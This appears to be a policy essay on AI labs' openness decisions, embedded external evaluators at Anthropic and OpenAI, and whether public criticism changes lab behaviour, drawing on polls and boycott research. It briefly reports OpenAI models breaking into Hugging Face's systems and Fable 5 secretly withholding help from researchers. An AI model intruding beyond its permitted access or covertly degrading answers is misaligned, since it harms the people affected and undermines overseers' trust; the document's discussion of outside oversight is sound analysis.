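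DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code on 11 November 2024, for non-commercial use only. To get the weights, scientists needed an academic affiliation and an approved request form. Approval took two or three days, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024). The form might put off a few people who meant harm, but the ban on commercial use fits a business reason for restricting access much better than a safety one.

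Academics could now run the program at scale and test it on new molecules, which met most of the letter's scientific demands. Drug companies still could not use it in their work. The critics had two advantages that critics of chatbots lack. They could hold a journal to its written policies, and universities could run the model once they had it. A lab that announces a chatbot on its own website is not bound by a journal's policies, and Wankowicz and colleagues thought that AlphaFold 3's level of disclosure would have suited a company website.

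### Outside testing in 2025 and 2026

Governments have begun testing some closed models before launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites CAISI's and UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as examples of deeper access than most outsiders get, although the companies still decide how much to allow. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them, so readers cannot judge their independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) found that most outside evaluators had tested versions of a model through an API without seeing the lab's live internal systems.

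METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face that July strengthened the case for earlier access. The safety organisation Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. In September Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

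Anthropic started hosting independent evaluators in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work and would publish its results, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not veto the conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms.

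| Evaluator and lab | Scale | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | "Employee-like" | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto over the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, evaluation and internal use of models, within set rules | Public reports; Apollo may describe the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected internal tests and records | Transluce edits its report; OpenAI may ask for redactions |

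OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for further access. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce may not publish results about it. This restriction is awkward because the Hugging Face incident made people worry about the period before a model is public. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and may publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

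Transluce itself says the pilot does not provide employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), agreed, but praised the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot.

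### How independent are the evaluators?

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is the best test so far. METR read the private version and published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

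*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions differed. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its best estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

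No outsider with only an API account could have discovered this. But Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, so readers had to trust METR about evidence they could not see. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended on it. This is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't tell readers what was removed.

Some critics doubt that METR can be independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. METR contradicted Anthropic in November, which counts against the suspicion that it would be lenient with friends. That does not answer Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

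*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies should not choose their own evaluators. Companies would pay into a fund, and its administrator would assign and pay the evaluator. A neutral body would settle disputes over access, and "insufficient evidence" would count as a valid finding, so that a lab could not pass by withholding information. Some of the authors work in the evaluation business, which would grow under such a system, but the proposals also address the weaknesses in the current pilots.

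The law so far does little to guarantee outside checks on models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not say what that means in practice. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly audit by a financially independent auditor, but the developer will hire the auditor, who will check compliance with the law rather than the model itself. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state recognise qualified evaluators but does not oblige any lab to use one.

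### Demands that research access cannot meet

Embedded evaluators give safety researchers much of what they have asked for, including access to raw reasoning and unreleased models, while the weights stay off the internet, as safety campaigners want. But only a few organisations get this access, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that researchers from poorer countries are consistently underrepresented among evaluators. Everyone else has to trust the evaluators' findings because they cannot repeat the tests.

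The compromise does not help people who want to use a model on their own terms. Hugging Face needed weights on its own machines to investigate the July break-in, and a report by METR would not have helped it. Customers of a closed model can still lose access overnight, as Fable 5's users did in June. The compromise does not help competitors either, and Anthropic still restricts the use of Fable for advanced AI development.

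Kembery and colleagues mention people who want to fine-tune a model for a language it handles badly. A start-up in Nairobi that wants better Swahili, for example, needs the weights or affordable fine-tuning access. Even a thorough examination of the model by outside evaluators would not meet that need.

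## Does criticism change what labs do?

When a lab changes its mind after an outcry, its critics may have persuaded it, or it may have had other reasons. Four questions help to separate the two:

- Did the change follow soon after the criticism?
- Did the lab give the criticism as a reason?
- Would competition, cost, a law or a government order have produced the same result?
- Did the change meet the critics' demand, or only soften the decision they disliked?

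The most important question is whether something other than criticism caused the change, because even a prompt apology is poor evidence of influence if the lab would have made the same change anyway. How fully the change met the critics' demand shows how much they gained, whatever the cause.

| Decision | Time after the criticism | Reason the lab gave | What else could explain it | Did it meet the demand? |
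|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases the full GPT-2, November 2019 | Nine months | To complete an example of staged release | A close copy and larger models were already public | Yes for the weights, but late |
| Google DeepMind promises AlphaFold 3's code and weights, May 2024 | Days | To allow academic use | Possibly plans it already had | Mostly for academics, not for drug companies |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, August 2025 | Years | Customer demand; Altman also admitted a past mistake | DeepSeek's R1 | Yes for weights, no for training data |
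| OpenAI summarises its training data, 2026 | Almost three years after the complaints about GPT-4 | California's law | The law is enough | Barely, since it names no dataset |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders, May 2026 | No clear link | The model refuses fewer requests | OpenAI had vetted cyber users since February | Partly, for people worried about misuse |
| Anthropic reveals Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | One day | It had "made the wrong tradeoff" | Fear of losing customers' trust | It ended the secrecy but kept the restriction |
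| Anthropic shuts down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Hours after the order | The government's order | The order is enough | It went beyond the order, since Americans lost access too |
| OpenAI and Google sign the open-weights letter, July 2026 | Days | Agreement with the letter | Signing cost them little | No, since neither promised any weights |
| Meta publishes Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Six months | Keeping the centre of open AI in America | Chinese competition; a promise made in April | Yes for weights, but with a restrictive licence |

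### Fable 5 and AlphaFold 3

Anthropic's apology over Fable 5 is the clearest case of criticism influencing a lab. Fortune (2026) described the critics' view that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) described a "huge outcry". Anthropic apologized in a statement to Wired the day after the launch. No law required it to make the limits visible, the government had not yet acted, and a day was too short for many customers to have left. Anthropic made the change even though it expected visible limits to block more innocent requests.

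Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive. Customers may stop paying for a model if they cannot trust its answers, and the critics were giving them a reason not to trust Fable's. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said the episode looked bad for a company that prides itself on working closely with academics. Criticism probably worked so quickly because it came from people who buy and recommend AI models.

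Critics got Anthropic to reveal the limits, which was the easier half of what they wanted because it didn't require giving anyone more help with advanced AI development.

Biologists gained more from their protest over AlphaFold 3, because they got a model they could run themselves. Google DeepMind promised the release while scientists were still signing the protest letter, which suggests the letter mattered. But the company may already have been considering an academic release, and the promise gave it six months to prepare one. The letter's effect is therefore less certain than that of the complaints about Fable.

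### The export order

The clearest case of a lab changing access for a reason other than criticism came two days after the apology, when the government's order led Anthropic to "abruptly disable" both models within hours. Anthropic began restoring them the day after the government lifted the controls.

The order that led to the shutdown followed a report by Amazon researchers criticizing Fable's safeguards. Persuasion can't explain the shutdown, because Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order. Neither can that week's public criticism, most of which was that Fable held back too much. The researchers' technical complaint reached the government and led to the shutdown within days, while protests outside Meta's office in 2023 did not stop Meta from publishing weights.

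### Muse Spark Open

The test can't settle why Meta published Muse Spark Open, because complaints, an earlier promise and competition all gave it reason to. Developers had complained about the closed Muse Spark since the spring, and in October they got the weights of a newer version. But on the day the closed model came out, before most of the complaints, Zuckerberg had said that the Muse family would include open models. Chinese labs also had the best open-weight models by October, so publishing let Meta lead the American labs in open-weight models.

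Competition alone might explain Meta's decision. Stanford HAI, the university's AI policy and research institute, reports that Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, also moved from a closed strategy to releasing the weights of some of its main models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that customers switch between open and closed models as their relative prices and abilities change. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, the computer scientist James Landay predicts that Chinese developers and smaller American labs will put more pressure on the leading companies to release capable open models. This evidence makes a commercial explanation plausible, but it doesn't show what Meta's managers were thinking.

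Meta gave the small Muse Glimmer the standard licence that developers had wanted for years, but attached conditions to Muse Spark Open, which large companies might pay for. Developers' complaints may have helped persuade Meta to publish something, but the different licences suggest that it probably chose the terms for commercial reasons.

Internal records might settle the question, but outsiders rarely see them. Altman's 2022 email about releasing a model to discourage competitors became public only because Musk sued OpenAI. A lab's public statements are weak evidence of its motives, because it can credit its critics to earn goodwill or give another reason to avoid encouraging more campaigns. Outsiders also struggle to determine countries' motives. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), published by a commission that advises Congress on China, calls it an open question whether China chose open models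 as a strategy or adapted to a shortage of chips.

### Six kinds of response

Labs have answered their critics in six main ways, and each satisfies some of them and disappoints others.

| Response | Example | Who is satisfied | Who still objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing in stages | GPT-2 | People who want time to study harm | Scientists who want to check results now; campaigners who want the weights kept private for good |
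| Vetting users | Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved defenders; people who fear misuse | People who don't qualify; those who distrust the lab as gatekeeper |
| Opening one part and closing another | gpt-oss, with public weights and private data | Developers who want to run and adapt a model | Scientists and authors who want to know what is in the data |
| Restrictive licences | Muse Spark Open | Hobbyists, researchers and small companies | Larger companies; open-source advocates; safety campaigners, because criminals ignore licences |
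| Making limits visible | Fable 5 after the apology | Customers who want an honest refusal | People who want the help that the model refuses |
| Publishing a position | The July letter; Amodei's reply to it | Allies and officials who want to know where a company stands | Anyone who needs access or protection now |

Staged release keeps the most people content, but only until the lab decides whether to take the last step.

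A lab could permanently satisfy both auditors and safety campaigners by publishing its data and keeping its weights private. When the big companies open anything, they usually release the weights and withhold the data, because public weights attract developers and publishing data can lead to lawsuits. This compromise suits developers and the lab's lawyers better than it suits auditors, authors or safety campaigners.

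Publishing a position is the easiest way for a lab to respond to criticism because it doesn't require changing any product. It can still be useful, since critics can later compare what the lab does with what it said. Zuckerberg's August essay, for example, made a specific promise about Muse Spark 1.2 that developers could check in October.

### Openness as a corporate strategy

In August 2023 David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* that openness can strengthen the companies that offer it. When outside programmers build on a company's free tools, their work fits its systems, and the company can adopt their improvements without paying. Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, two free toolkits for building AI, are important examples. The three also argued that companies use the language of openness to seek lighter regulation. In their view, even a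 very open model leaves the computing power, the data and the route to customers in the hands of a few large firms.

They were not arguing for closed models. The AI Now Institute, a research group that Whittaker co-founded and West helps to lead, cites their paper in arguing for "meaningful openness", which it believes can challenge concentrated power. It objects that a few large companies act as gatekeepers by putting models, data and tools behind restrictive licences and high prices. Muse Spark Open would probably only partly satisfy the institute.

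If self-interest drives these decisions, a company will open what helps it and close what it can sell. Meta's choices in 2026 fit this well, since it gave away a small model, attached conditions to a large one and kept its best model closed. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss two days before the closed GPT-5 also fits. But self-interest can explain almost any choice after the fact. It is more useful for predicting which parts a company will open, because a company that regularly gave away its best-selling product would prove that prediction wrong.

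*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) extended the charge of self-interest to everybody in the debate. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell University computer scientist who disclosed that he also works for Google DeepMind, published the essay on 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter. He argued that open models threaten the very high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face proposed a $100 million settlement that looked to Artzi like a gift to that platform. Academics support open models because their research depends on them, and Artzi said his own does too.

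He thought these interests kept the debate shallow and that two questions got too little attention. The first is who will pay for open models. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a large model also takes expensive chips and electricity. If Chinese labs rely heavily on distillation, closed labs are funding much of the cost of open models. The second is how much China's government supports its open-model labs through subsidies and industrial policy, which outsiders can't fully measure.

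Artzi took the safety argument seriously. He accepted that safeguards on closed models can fail, but compared releasing a model openly to leaving a pistol on the table instead of locking it in a cabinet. His essay is most persuasive as a warning against judging arguments by who makes them. If every side has something to gain, pointing out one side's interest doesn't show that it is wrong. Similarly, if a lab would profit from meeting a demand, meeting it doesn't show that the lab listens to critics.

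### When companies give in to protest

Research on boycotts offers a comparison with other industries. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examines why some companies conceded to boycotters' demands and others did not, using boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. According to a Scholars Strategy Network summary of the research, 25% of the targets conceded. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy media attention.

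King argues that a boycott threatens a company mostly indirectly, through the press. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, he says the typical boycott has little effect on sales because people keep buying out of habit and many boycotters were never customers, such as animal-rights activists who boycott KFC. The amount of media coverage predicted success better than the number of petition signers or participants. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports on a related study of 133 boycotts against 177 companies, which King found in five newspapers. It says a target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national print coverage.

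Journalists may give more space to boycotts that already look likely to succeed, so some of the link between coverage and concessions may not be causal. AI disputes also differ from boycotts because the loudest critics are often paying customers who keep using the product. But the Fable 5 apology fits King's account well. It followed a burst of coverage about one well-known company, and the complaint damaged that company's reputation for honesty. Meta's closure of the Galactica demo after two days of ridicule also fits.

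King also suggested that companies might do better to "wait it out", because so many now face campaigns that the public can't follow any one campaign for long. OpenAI did something like this with the jokes about its name, which went on for years before it published gpt-oss. Companies can also change the subject. The Scholars Strategy Network describes other work by King on how companies under attack publicise the good they do, most often when they have a good reputation to protect. Labs that answer a complaint about access with an essay on their values may be doing the same.

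King's sample leaves out every boycott that the national newspapers ignored, so the success rate of all boycotts is probably lower than 25%. The nine decisions in the first table have a similar bias, because each was part of a dispute that attracted attention. The table omits any planned release that a lab quietly dropped for fear of an outcry, so it misses some of the influence critics have. It also omits the many complaints that labs ignored and everyone forgot. Nobody can say which omission is larger, so the table can't show how often criticism works.

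### Whose criticism is heard?

Anthropic responded to developers in a day and to officials in hours. Other companies also have influence, since OpenAI and Google joined the open-weights letter within days of people noticing their absence. Ordinary people have fewer ways to make a lab listen. King (2011) points out that companies leave decisions to a few senior managers and give people who don't own shares fewer regular channels of influence than governments do.

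There is some direct evidence of what the American public thinks about open release, but it predates most of the releases that later divided the industry. AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% of voters opposed making powerful AI models open source, 23% supported it, and about three in ten took neither side. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters online in September 2023. The institute campaigns for caution on AI, so its questions deserve a close look. It left the term "weights" out of this one because few people would have known it, so some respondents may not have understood what a company would be releasing.

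A later poll for the same institute has a clearer problem in its wording. TIME reported in 2024 that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible. But the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Few people would want such tools released, and someone who opposed releasing them could still favour publishing most models.

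The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, on the two days after Fable 5's launch, and 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Downloaded weights have no such switch, so voters who took the idea literally would have to oppose open weights for these systems. But the question didn't mention downloads, and some respondents may have imagined an emergency button in a data centre. The full results (*AI Toplines*, 2026) also show that 64% favoured and 16% opposed limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, which can also obtain weights released for public download.

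These polls suggest that voters are warier of open release than the companies and developers who dominated the dispute in July 2026. But many voters have probably thought little about it, while developers whose products depend on a free model have a strong reason to complain. A lab that judged opinion by its critics on social media would hear far more from those developers than from voters.

The public also wants some openness. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 89% wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The respondents also shared some of Artzi's suspicion, with 43% thinking that industry-drafted rules mainly serve the companies and only 9% that they mainly protect the public.

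The loudest critics may not represent their profession. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey took place after OpenAI announced GPT-2, when much of the public argument came from researchers who wanted the model released. Only 22% said researchers must always share a trained model, while 84% said they must always share a general description of their methods. On average, respondents thought the profession should encourage sharing models but not require it. Most (59%) also agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical consequences of research before publishing it. Answers about sharing did not differ significantly between researchers at universities and those at companies.

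*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, public or private control, and national or international rules. People generally preferred safety to innovation and public control to self-regulation by companies. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 65% of American voters wanted the government to review the most capable models before release, while 22% preferred voluntary review.

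Critics are more likely to change a lab's behaviour through legislation than by complaining to the company. But a law can also achieve little. OpenAI, for example, responded only vaguely to California's training-data law.
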